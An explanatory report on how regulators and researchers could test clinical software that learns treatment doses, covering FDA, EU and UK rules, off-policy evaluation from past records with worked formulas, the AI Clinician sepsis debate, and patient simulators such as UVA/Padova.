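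Many researchers are wary of automatic updates. In *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, Longo, Merone and colleagues (2026) warn that unsupervised retraining can introduce untested behaviour that endangers patients. They prefer the approach of VIOLA-AI, an imaging project in which radiologists correct the software's labels on new scans before developers use them for near-real-time retraining. This works for scans because an expert can look at one and supply the correct label, but no expert can supply the outcome of a dose the patient didn't get.

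### FDA's questions about generative AI

In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, communicates no regulatory expectations, and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. The paper concerns generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other content, often from open-ended requests. The ward's dosing software isn't generative, but FDA's questions about products that change after release apply to it almost word for word.

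The FDA is considering two scales for risk, based on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. In an example from the upper end of the first scale, Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) says that software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The ward's software would move up the first scale if it ordered doses itself instead of recommending them.

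Before marketing, a company would run standard tests of the finished product and then carry out "clinical confirmation" in realistic conditions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists five methods, in order of rigour:

1. evaluation on past patients' data
2. shadow deployment, which is a silent trial
3. standardised encounters with actors
4. clinicians' review of real cases
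5. a prospective study, sometimes with random assignment

FDA suggests that not every device would need the fifth. But in the first four, no patient receives a dose that the system chose, so they leave out the essential step for a system that learns which dose works.

FDA also asks how companies should choose outcomes and sample sizes. WSGR, a law firm, reports two further questions: whether the clinician and the AI should sometimes be evaluated together, and whether the device should sometimes be compared with the care patients would get without it. On the dosing ward, that second comparison would require the system to beat the 65% that doctors already achieve by using both doses, rather than dose A's 60%.

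Software can change after release because the company updates it, the model keeps evolving, or another firm updates an underlying model. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA is weighing options that range from a note in the company's own quality records to authorisation before each change takes effect. Change control plans are one possible mechanism. A company might also repeat the original tests on the changed product.

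The most important question is whether FDA could accept more uncertainty before marketing in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift. The case for this trade is stronger for software that keeps changing than for most devices, because a study before launch covers only the versions that existed then. Innolitics, a consultancy with a commercial interest in the outcome because it helps companies through FDA review, makes this argument and adds that studies before launch can bankrupt a company.

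Lenz is more sceptical in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). The FDA has previously offered to accept later data in place of some earlier evidence, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to do so. Lenz also criticises the paper for not discussing how companies should set pass marks for products whose outputs vary.

With the guardrail above, monitoring one ward would take about a year to detect a ten-point fall, while combining the results of 100 such wards would reveal the same average fall within three months. But if each ward's system learned separately, the combined average would hide a single ward stuck on the wrong dose. A company that asked to sell a learning system on less evidence should therefore have to show how it would find such a ward.

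### What the comments asked for

FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, care providers and device companies took part. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) gives the clearest statement of the business position. The Chamber wants companies to test specific tasks under defined conditions instead of trying to prove general "competency". It asks FDA for examples of when a silent trial is enough, and for requirements that rise gradually with risk, so that a small difference in how a company describes its product doesn't greatly increase its burden.

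Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt FDA has authority over software able to do a doctor's job. The same groups had already disagreed in a consultation FDA opened in September 2025 on monitoring AI devices in use. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies wanted FDA to rely on existing rules.

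Companies may wait years for FDA guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points to the agency's 2019 paper on changing software, which led to an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance only years later. In the meantime, FDA made policy case by case, authorising its first change control plans as early as 2020. A company with a learning system may likewise first find out what FDA requires through its own application.

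### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Two EU laws would apply to the dosing software as a product. Under the Medical Device Regulation, most software that guides treatment needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before they go on sale. The AI Act classes AI in such devices as high-risk and adds requirements, which the notified body can check in the same assessment.

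Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system normally triggers a new assessment. Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment. Article 15 requires developers of these systems to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later inputs. This can happen when a model retrains on records in which successful treatment has hidden the danger the patient was in.

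The AI Act's exception is like a US change control plan. The Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, has no matching clause, and a manufacturer may still need its notified body's approval for a change that affects safety or performance, even if its list of planned changes satisfies the AI Act.

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products, including medical devices, that already have their own EU safety laws.

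A first test on a ward would probably count as a clinical investigation of a device, which needs ethics approval and often involves the national regulator. EU drug-trial law might also apply because the software assigns doses. A hospital that builds software for its own patients can follow lighter in-house rules, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs.

Great Britain has separate device rules and no equivalent of the AI Act. Before investigating a device without marketing approval, the sponsor must normally give the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) 60 days' notice. In 2023 the MHRA, FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for change control plans. In 2024 the MHRA launched the AI Airlock, in which companies work with the regulator and the National Health Service to find out what evidence a difficult AI product needs.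 One of the first participants, Newton's Tree, brought a service for detecting drift in hospital AI. The dosing software would suit the programme, but taking part would not authorise the product or replace ethics approval. More changes may follow, since US and UK officials discussed better frameworks for generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

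### Clearance without evidence of benefit

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The American Hospital Association puts the share at more than 96%, according to 24x7 Magazine. To clear a product, the FDA must find it at least as safe and effective as the older one for the same intended use. A company can often show this for scan-reading software by testing it on stored scans, without showing that patients live longer or leave hospital sooner.

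Lunde (2026) looked for such evidence in a review for *PLOS Digital Health*, searching a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of all 1,357 AI devices that FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. The review found registered prospective trials for 34 of them, or 2.5%. Twelve devices had posted results, and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

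The gap is far too large for missed trials to explain most of it, though the search may have missed some, such as those registered without the product's name. Lunde blames financial incentives, the 510(k) route itself and the difficulty of running trials in several hospitals. A measuring tool that saves a radiologist ten minutes may not need a mortality trial, but software that chooses treatments is meant to improve patient outcomes, so a hospital shouldn't take clearance as a reason to skip its own test.

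A hospital could learn even less from the clearance of a learning system, because FDA would have reviewed the system before it learned from that hospital's patients. The agency does guard against one kind of bio-creep. A company that compares its device with one that has a change control plan must use the version from before any changes under the plan, at least until a later submission has cleared the changed version.

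Many learning systems may never go through this process, because hospitals will build them for their own use. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA head now at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres both develop and use. He opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. Three experts supported the plan in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

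Such a framework could suit the dosing ward, which has no product to sell and wants its system to adapt to local patients. A hospital can also observe its own records and staff more closely than a distant manufacturer can. But the hospital would be judging software that its own researchers built, using data from only 200 patients a year. An independent safety committee and a shared record of failures across hospitals would make the proposal much stronger.

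## Can past patient records replace a live test?

Past records can give a useful estimate of how a fixed policy would have performed, but only if they contain every reason the doctors had for their treatment choices. They are a poorer test of a learning system, which needs the outcomes of its own choices to learn. Researchers still rely on records far more than on any other kind of test. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies from the past ten years that had trained treatment policies on existing data. Of these, 45 evaluated the policy on past data alone, two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective trial on people.

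### Counting the patients who match

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new policy would perform from data collected under a different one. Suppose the dosing ward has records of 1,000 past patients, and doctors gave 200 of them dose A. An analyst who wants to estimate how often treatment would have succeeded if everyone had received A can use only those 200 patients' records. If treatment succeeded for 120 of them, the simplest estimate is 60%.

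That estimate is fair only if the 200 resemble the other 800. Importance weighting, the same correction that analysts apply to a learning system's own data, adjusts for differences that appear in the record:

estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ *r*ᵢ × *m*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ

Here *n* is the number of patients and *r*ᵢ is the reward for patient *i*. *m*ᵢ is 1 if the new policy would have chosen the dose in the record and 0 otherwise. *p*ᵢ is the probability that doctors would give that patient the recorded dose. If every patient had a 20% chance of getting A, each success on A counts five times, and the estimate is 120 × 5 / 1,000 = 60%, as before.

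Now suppose the doctors gave A to 80 of the 200 patients with weak kidneys (40%) and 120 of the other 800 (15%). Each of the 80 counts 2.5 times and each of the 120 counts about 6.7 times, so the two groups again stand for 200 and 800 patients.

*Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) applies this formula to search engines that choose some of their results at random, give every option some chance of being chosen, and store the probability of each choice. Hospitals rarely have these probabilities because their doctors didn't choose at random, so the analyst has to estimate from the records how likely each choice was.

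The method has few matching patients to use when a policy makes several decisions about the same person. If doctors chose A 20% of the time at each of five successive decisions, only 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, of records match a policy of always giving A. Among 1,000 patients, there is a 73% chance that nobody matches. If one patient matches and recovers, that patient counts 3,125 times and the estimated success rate is 312%. Researchers often divide by the total weight instead of the number of patients, which is called weighted importance sampling. This would lower the estimate to 100%, still based on one patient.

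A policy of always giving B would match 33% of the same records, because doctors chose B 80% of the time. Records are therefore most informative about policies that differ little from what doctors already did.

Past records can provide too little information to evaluate a treatment policy even when each patient has only two decisions. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated policies for choosing drugs to prevent clots after a stroke, using a Korean registry with 44,894 recent patients. Each patient had one decision in the acute phase and one at discharge. After weighting, the effective sample size was 0.21% of the total, or about 94 patients.

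### Filling the gaps with a model

A model-based estimator uses the whole dataset. The analyst trains a model to predict each patient's outcome at each dose, then averages the predictions for the doses that the new policy would choose. This gives steadier estimates than weighting, but the model may be wrong, especially about doses that few patients received.

For a series of decisions, a common version is fitted Q-evaluation. It first learns to predict the final outcome from the patient's condition and the last treatment. It then uses those predictions to learn the value of the treatment before that, and so on back to the start, assuming that the new policy makes the later choices. Some researchers skip this evaluation and report the value that the learning algorithm assigned to its own policy during training. Rhee found that, in about 450 training runs, this shortcut gave values 5 to 131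 times as high as fitted Q-evaluation did.

Doubly robust estimators correct a model's predictions with weighted outcomes, as the refined method for learning systems did with its starting guess:

estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ [ *g*ᵢ + (*m*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ) × (*r*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ) ]

The new term, *g*ᵢ, is the model's prediction for patient *i* under the new policy. Suppose the model predicts a 55% success rate on A for every patient. That would mean 110 successes among the 200 patients who received A, but the ward recorded 120. Each of the 10 extra successes counts five times, which adds 50 successes per 1,000 patients and raises the estimate from 55% to 60%.

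The name comes from the fact that the estimate is sound in large samples if either the model or the probabilities are right.

### Reasons that nobody recorded

All of these methods assume that patients who look alike in the record really are alike, apart from the dose they received. That is false for the quarter of the ward's patients who look very ill in a way the record doesn't capture. If doctors nearly always gave those patients B, the data would look like this:

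| | Received A | Succeeded | Received B | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked very ill | 10 | 3 (30%) | 240 | 96 (40%) |
| Did not | 190 | 133 (70%) | 560 | 448 (80%) |
| What the analyst sees | 200 | 136 (68%) | 800 | 544 (68%) |

Importance weighting gives 68% for a policy of always giving A, which is eight points too high. A model trained on these records also predicts 68%, and the doubly robust correction is zero because the predictions fit the recorded outcomes perfectly. All three methods therefore miss B's ten-point advantage. A million more records of the same kind would make the analyst more confident without correcting the error. Zhao recommends comparing several estimators as a diagnostic check, not as a reason to ignore the assumptions they share.

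Some missing reasons are more dangerous than this one. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) warns that a policy may learn to withdraw treatment by copying decisions made for patients who were moving to comfort care. A doctor may rightly stop a drug because a dying patient no longer wants it, but software given only the vital signs and the stopped drug could recommend stopping it for a patient who wants to live. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* therefore asks readers to check whether the AI had access to every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions.

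Analysts can at least estimate how much an unrecorded reason for choosing a dose could distort the results. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes setting a limit on the influence of unrecorded factors and calculating a range of possible values for the policy. If such factors could have halved or doubled any patient's odds of receiving A, each of the 200 patients on A could represent between three and nine people. Dose A's success rate could then be anywhere from 41% to 86%. The range includes the true rate if a factor of two was the right limit, but the analyst can't check this from the records, and the range is too wide to help the ward choose a dose.

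Even when a policy passes such a check, the choice of reward can bias the result. Rhee scored patients mainly by their disability three months after the stroke, with a penalty if they got worse in the first days. On a scale about 1.4 points wide, the new policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). A standard calculation suggested that only a very strong unrecorded factor could explain this difference. Rhee then subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's condition on arrival, and the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). Much of the apparent gain had come from how ill the patients already were. The subtraction may also have removed about a quarter of any real treatment effect, but that is too little to explain why the estimate fell by three quarters.

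### Replay: running a learner through old cases

So far the new policy has been fixed. To evaluate a learning procedure, an analyst can use replay, which *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) proposed for software that picks news stories. For the dosing ward it would work like this:

1. Start the learner with no data and show it the first patient's features, but not the dose or the outcome.
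2. Let the learner choose a dose.
3. If its choice matches the record, reveal the outcome, add it to the score and let the learner update.
4. If its choice doesn't match, discard the patient and leave the learner unchanged.
5. Move on to the next patient.

Replay works if the original doses were assigned at random. Suppose a past trial on the ward assigned A or B by coin toss. The learner's choice would match the assigned dose half the time, regardless of how ill the patient was. The matched patients are then a fair sample, and the learner gets the same kind of outcome data as it would have in live use.

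Ordinary records lack this property. In the table above, doctors gave A mostly to patients who looked well, so the learner's choice of A would match the record mostly for those patients. The measured success rate would be 68% for both doses, which would give the learner no basis for choosing B over A.

Even with perfect randomisation, the test shows learning only on the records where the learner's choice matches the treatment given. With two equally likely doses, 1,000 records give a run of about 500 patients. This shows how the learner does over its first 500 patients, but not over the next 500. With the 25 drug combinations that sepsis researchers often use, the same records would give a run of about 40. The International Stroke Trial, with its four treatments, would give a run of about 4,900.

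If the original trial assigned treatments with unequal but known probabilities, the analyst can restore the balance by discarding some matches on the treatment given more often. For example, if the trial randomly gave A to 20% of patients and B to the rest, the analyst would keep every match on A and a quarter of the matches on B, leaving about 200 of the 1,000 patients. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) describes this extension and compares replay with live results from Yahoo's website. It also notes that choosing every option with equal probability may be unrealistic in riskier applications.

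Replay also treats each case as independent of the learner's earlier choices. This is reasonable for a starting dose given once to each patient, but less so for a dose that changes every day. Replay cannot show how nurses and doctors would react to the system, or whether real outcomes would arrive in time for the next update.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to find a better policy in old records is the AI Clinician, which recommends fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston. They divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks, sorted the blocks into 750 states of health and allowed 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor in each state. They gave the model 100 points when a patient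 survived to 90 days and deducted 100 when a patient died.

The team built 500 versions and used weighted importance sampling to choose the one with the best guaranteed performance. Its estimated score on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the AI's suggestions, though differences in how ill the patients were could explain this, as in the sedation study. The team called for prospective testing. The university's press release, headlined *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, said the team planned to trial the system in UK hospitals.

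Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the 500 versions in the original results, a policy of giving no fluids and no vasopressors also scored higher than the doctors. They argued that importance sampling gives almost no weight to patients whom the AI would have treated differently, so difficult cases hardly affected the AI's score if it disagreed with the doctors about how to treat them. The doctors' own score included the patients who died despite good care.

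The critics also objected to the four-hour blocks. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and a vasopressor can restore it within minutes, so the average for the block may look normal. The AI could then learn that patients with normal blood pressure need vasopressors. When Jeter and colleagues built their own version, it recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

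In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the no-drug estimate counts only patients who received no drugs, and that these patients are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They had also restricted it to actions that doctors took fairly often. In more than two thirds of the 750 states, over 5% of patients had received the action it recommended.

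They also pointed out that the critics had tested a different model on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and rightly added that one patient's chart proves little. They accepted that four hours is coarse and wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

Their answer on the no-drug policy is less reassuring. If the method can rank that policy above the doctors' decisions because it compares different patients, a high score for another policy needs further evidence too. A 5% share at each step is also weak evidence for a whole course of treatment, because the average record had about 14 blocks. If doctors had agreed with the AI on half of all decisions, only about one patient in 16,000 would have matched it throughout.

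Later studies have tested AI advice in conditions closer to real care, but they have not yet shown that it benefits patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested how the AI Clinician's suggestions affected prescribing in 24 scenarios taken from old records. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors examined a mannequin and received safe or unsafe AI advice about six mock patients.

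The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a study in two NHS trusts that an ethics committee approved in January 2022. Researchers would first run the system without showing its output to the doctors on duty, then display the output to test acceptability. A second study, *AI Clinician XP2*, was due to enrol 64 participants between February and June 2023. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 pilot study* lists the questions for clinicians, including whether they would intervene if the AI's dose were about to be given automatically. The registry entry has not changed since the study's start date and lists the status as "unknown". No trial seems to have tested whether following the AI Clinician saves lives.

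A newer study supports the critics' worry about difficult cases. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. Its recommendations were better than the original decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 physicians six complex decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have chosen it only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice. The researchers could not have predicted this from the records alone, because the records don't show how physicians react to the advice.

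### When fixed intervals reverse cause and effect

Jeter and colleagues had described how grouping records into four-hour blocks could mislead a learning system. Frost and colleagues measured this problem in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin. They looked for cases in which a high glucose reading led to more insulin, or a low one to less. The typical gap between a high reading and the change in dose was 14 minutes. They then grouped the records into intervals of one to four hours, as 43 of the 50 studies in their review had done in some form.

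Over 70% of these glucose and insulin pairs fell in the same interval, which reversed their apparent order. Suppose a nurse measures high glucose at 10:05 and raises the insulin at 10:19. With four-hour intervals, both events fall between 08:00 and 12:00. Researchers usually pair a treatment with the measurements from the previous interval, which excludes results from after the treatment began. The insulin increase is then paired with the readings from 04:00 to 08:00, and the high glucose appears to come after it, so a learner could learn that insulin raises glucose.

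Shortening the intervals to one hour only partly helps, because the two events, 14 minutes apart, still share an interval about 77% of the time. Averaging also hides dangerous readings. A reading of 3 mmol/L (too low) and one of 13 mmol/L (too high) average to a healthy 8 mmol/L.

Frost and colleagues tested what this does to a policy in a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, where they could measure how each policy really performed. A competent but imperfect learner played the doctor, adjusting insulin at random intervals of between ten minutes and two hours, and generated 10 million steps of data. The team trained three algorithms on those data with the original timing, with every ten-minute step treated as a new decision, and with averages over two or four hours. One algorithm copied the simulated doctor, and the other two were designed to improve on it. The team trained each combination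 50 times.

With the original timing, both algorithms designed to improve on the simulated doctor did so. Performance fell as the intervals grew longer. After training on four-hour averages, all three algorithms did worse than the simulated doctor who had produced the data, and up to 60% worse than they did when trained with the original timing.

Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal the failure. Its predictions were fairly accurate for the data with the original timing and for the ten-minute version. For policies trained on averaged data, however, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than they achieved in the simulator, because it used the same distorted data as the training. A research team that followed the usual practice could therefore take a harmful policy into a trial because it scored well.

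The size of the effect may differ in hospitals. The simulated doctor made decisions at random times, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient is getting worse, and the simulator tracked far fewer measurements than an intensive-care record does. The study also left out algorithms that first build a model of how patients respond, as the AI Clinician does. However, the simulator made prediction easier in one respect, because the simulated doctor had no unrecorded reasons for its choices. Even the accurate predictions therefore depended on a condition that real records rarely meet.

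Choosing the best-scoring of many policies further inflates its estimated benefit. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025), Desman, Hong and colleagues trained 200 models to set insulin doses and picked the one with the best lower confidence limit on 920 test patients. Its estimated advantage over the doctors was 1.29 points on those patients and 0.39 on 649 patients from other hospitals. Differences between the hospitals may explain some of the drop, but the best score among 200 models is usually too high, partly because of chance. Senior intensivists who didn't know who had chosen each dose rated the model's doses at least as highly as those of senior colleagues. This suggests that the policy is sensible, but not that patients would do better on it.

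### What records can do well

Past records are useful for ruling out policies that have little support in the data. Suppose a candidate policy for the dosing ward gives A to everyone with weak kidneys, but only 3 of the 200 such patients in the records received A. Any estimate of the policy's results for that group would depend on those three people. The hospital can drop that part of the policy before anyone is at risk, or at least not treat a high score as a reason to use it. Only data from new patients could show whether the doctors avoided A for a good reason or out of habit.

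Past records can also expose a badly chosen reward. The sedation study did this by training two policies with different rewards on the same patients. Zhao argues that if small changes in the reward lead to very different policies, the researchers have found a problem with the reward, not a better policy. It is much safer to discover this in past records than while treating patients.

A third use of past records is to test the software. Replaying ordinary records can show whether the software crashes on a missing kidney result, updates the right dose and keeps its odds within the permitted limits, because those checks don't depend on why a doctor chose a dose. Replay on these records can't show how well a learner would treat patients.

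*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends off-policy evaluation before a trial, with checks on how far the result depends on its assumptions. For a learning system, its own records may be the best ones to use. If the ward's proof of concept stores every action probability, later analysts won't have to guess how likely each dose was. Forty patients at even odds would still leave a standard error of about 14 points, so the ward would need records from many more patients before it could use them to choose between policies.

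## Can simulated patients replace a live test?

Past records hold the outcome of only one treatment per patient, but a simulator can produce an outcome for any dose a learning system chooses. The system can choose a treatment, update on the result and repeat this for thousands of simulated patients without endangering anyone. However, somebody has to program how those patients respond, which is partly what a live test is meant to find out. Even for type 1 diabetes, which has the best-established simulator, the FDA accepts simulated patients as a substitute for laboratory animals but not for people.

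### Four kinds of simulated patient

| Kind of simulator | What goes in | What comes out | How researchers can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations of physiology | Rates at which the body absorbs, makes and uses a substance | A level over time, such as blood glucose | Give real people the same meal or dose and compare the readings |
| Models fitted to patient records | Past patients' features, treatments and outcomes | A predicted outcome for each treatment | Predict outcomes in records left out of the fitting |
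| Models of behaviour | Earlier trials' data on when people respond | An action, such as opening an app | Compare the response rates with those in a later trial |
| Language models playing patients | A written case and instructions | Answers to questions | Ask clinicians whether the answers fit the case |

A simulator fitted to flawed records inherits their flaws. The dosing ward's past records made doses A and B look equally good, so in a simulator fitted to them, even a perfect learning system would find no difference between the two. Checking the simulator against records left out of the fitting would not expose the error, because those records contain the same pattern.

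Some simulators adjust a real patient's record instead of generating a new one. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) uses this kind of replay to check new versions of insulin-dosing software. Suppose a patient's glucose was 9 mmol/L at three o'clock, and the new version would have given one more unit of insulin at noon. If a unit lowers this patient's glucose by 2 mmol/L, the replayed reading is 7. The replay keeps the sensor's real errors and the effects of unrecorded snacks. But it assumes that insulin's effect is proportional to the dose, so five extra units would give an impossible reading of −1. The method is therefore useful only when the new version's doses are close to the old one's.

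Patients' behaviour can matter as much as their physiology. The designers of Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, built simulated users from brushing data in an earlier study. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models both behaviour and physiology in a diabetes simulator where the software recommends insulin or food and the simulated patient may not comply.

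The newest simulated patients use language models. Microsoft researchers built one such test from 304 difficult published cases. A language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the doctor or AI asks for it. Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, point out that this test and a similar one based on conversations with patients have no penalty for delay, keep the patient stable and return every test result immediately. A language model could help a hospital test how a dosing system explains its recommendations to a reluctant patient, but it can't reliably predict how that patient would respond to the drug.

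### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take it as a drug. Too little leaves their blood glucose high, and too much can lower it dangerously. Researchers at the Universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator to test artificial pancreas software, which reads a glucose sensor and controls an insulin pump. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator's 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. The simulator also imitates the sensor's errors and the delay before insulin delivered under the skin reaches the blood.

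In outline, the model calculates from moment to moment:

change in blood glucose = glucose from the liver + glucose from food − use by the brain and red blood cells − loss through the kidneys − net flow into other tissues

Each virtual patient is a set of values for the model's 26 free parameters, such as how strongly insulin acts on the liver. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) reports that the developers at first had reliable data on how these values vary only for adults without diabetes. They assumed that the values vary by the same amount in people with diabetes and changed some of the averages. They then raised insulin sensitivity for children and lowered it for adolescents.

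In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of such control software. Three months later the agency allowed a trial in people on the basis of simulation alone. *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus* (Cobelli, Maran and colleagues, 2010) reported an early trial of a controller designed entirely in simulation. There were 5 episodes of low glucose overnight with the controller, compared with 23 with ordinary pump treatment.

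But trials in people also exposed a serious error. Low glucose was much more frequent in real patients than in virtual ones, according to *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014). The simulator had therefore underestimated the very harm that its users most needed to prevent. Part of the fault lay in the formula for how fast tissues such as muscle take up glucose under insulin. The corrected version is

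uptake = [*V*₀ + *V*₁ × *X* × (1 + *r* × risk)] × *G* / (*K* + *G*)

Here *X* is the action of insulin, *G* is the glucose in the tissues, and *V*₀, *V*₁, *K* and *r* are parameters of the virtual patient. The old formula lacked the term *r* × risk. As glucose fell, *G* / (*K* + *G*) fell too, so uptake slowed, which gave the virtual patient some protection from low glucose. In real people, insulin's effect grows when glucose is low. The new risk term is zero at or above the patient's usual glucose level, and rises as glucose falls until it levels off at 3.3 mmol/L. The developers also added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

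The developers checked the new version against 96 glucose profiles recorded after meals in 24 people, and the frequency of low glucose now matched well. That comparison used the virtual adults, so it doesn't show how realistic the 200 younger virtual patients are. The developers had also begun to discard virtual patients with implausible or very unusual combinations of parameters. This makes the group more believable, but real hospitals still have to treat unusual patients.

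The 2008 and 2013 versions of the UVA/Padova simulator still produced the same glucose curve for the same meal at breakfast and at dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) added variation over the day and said the simulator's valid range had grown from a single meal to a single day. A system that learns over weeks needs a simulator that is valid for longer than a day, because patients fall ill, change their habits and gain weight.

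Many researchers also use open-source copies of the simulator that the FDA accepted. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* cites the FDA's approval of the simulator to support a test on 20 virtual patients, but the test was run on a copy. *A Principled Framework* is more careful, stating that its open-source simulator is not the version the FDA accepted and leaves out illness and hydration.

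### Why sepsis and sedation are harder

Glucose control suits simulation because a sensor can measure the main outcome every few minutes, and treatment relies mainly on one drug, whose effect appears within hours. Researchers can also measure the glucose flows that the model represents by giving volunteers meals containing labelled glucose.

Even a closely related disease is difficult to simulate. The Padova group's simulator for type 2 diabetes used data from 204 healthy people and 51 with early disease. *Tailoring the Padova Type 2 Diabetes Simulator for Treatment Guidance* warns that it is unsuitable for testing treatments in advanced disease or in other age or ethnic groups. Collecting the same measurements from each of those groups would be slow, expensive and burdensome for patients.

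Sepsis has no single measurement comparable to glucose in diabetes. Two patients with the same blood pressure may have different infections and failing organs, and one may need more fluid while the other needs less. Survival, the most important outcome, may not be known for weeks. A simulator would need equations for the infection, the immune response, the heart and the kidneys, and nobody can measure all of these at the bedside. Researchers could instead fit a model to patient records, but doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing treatments would bias its estimates of treatment effects.

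Sedation is a mixed case. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* describes simulations of both propofol sedation and the artificial pancreas. Sedation during an operation of a few hours resembles the artificial pancreas, since a pump delivers one main drug and a monitor tracks its effect. In intensive care, sedation can last for days in patients who are also in pain, confused or dying. A model of propofol in the blood could not show which of the two sedation policies trained on past records was safer.

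No regulator appears to have accepted a simulator for either condition the way the FDA accepted UVA/Padova. *DiabAgent* (2026), which tests an AI agent on simulated people with diabetes, names intensive care as a possible next use but notes that each new field would need its own devices, simulator and score.

### Running the same ward a thousand times

A live test on the dosing ward is one run of a learning procedure, but designers can repeat the run in a simulator as often as they like. Because they set the true success rates, they can also calculate the regret, which nobody can observe on a real ward.

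Suppose the procedure alternates doses A and B for 40 patients, then gives every later patient the dose that did better, tossing a coin if they tie. If the simulated success rates are 60% for A and 70% for B, the procedure chooses A, the worse dose, in about 25% of runs. With 1,000 runs, the margin of error on that figure is less than three percentage points.

The answer depends much more on the assumed success rates. The procedure chooses the wrong dose in about 37% of runs if B succeeds in 65% of patients, and in about 8% if B succeeds in 80%. The ward cannot find out which rate is correct by running more simulations. It also cannot learn from them whether B is the better dose, because B wins in the simulator only if a programmer made it better.

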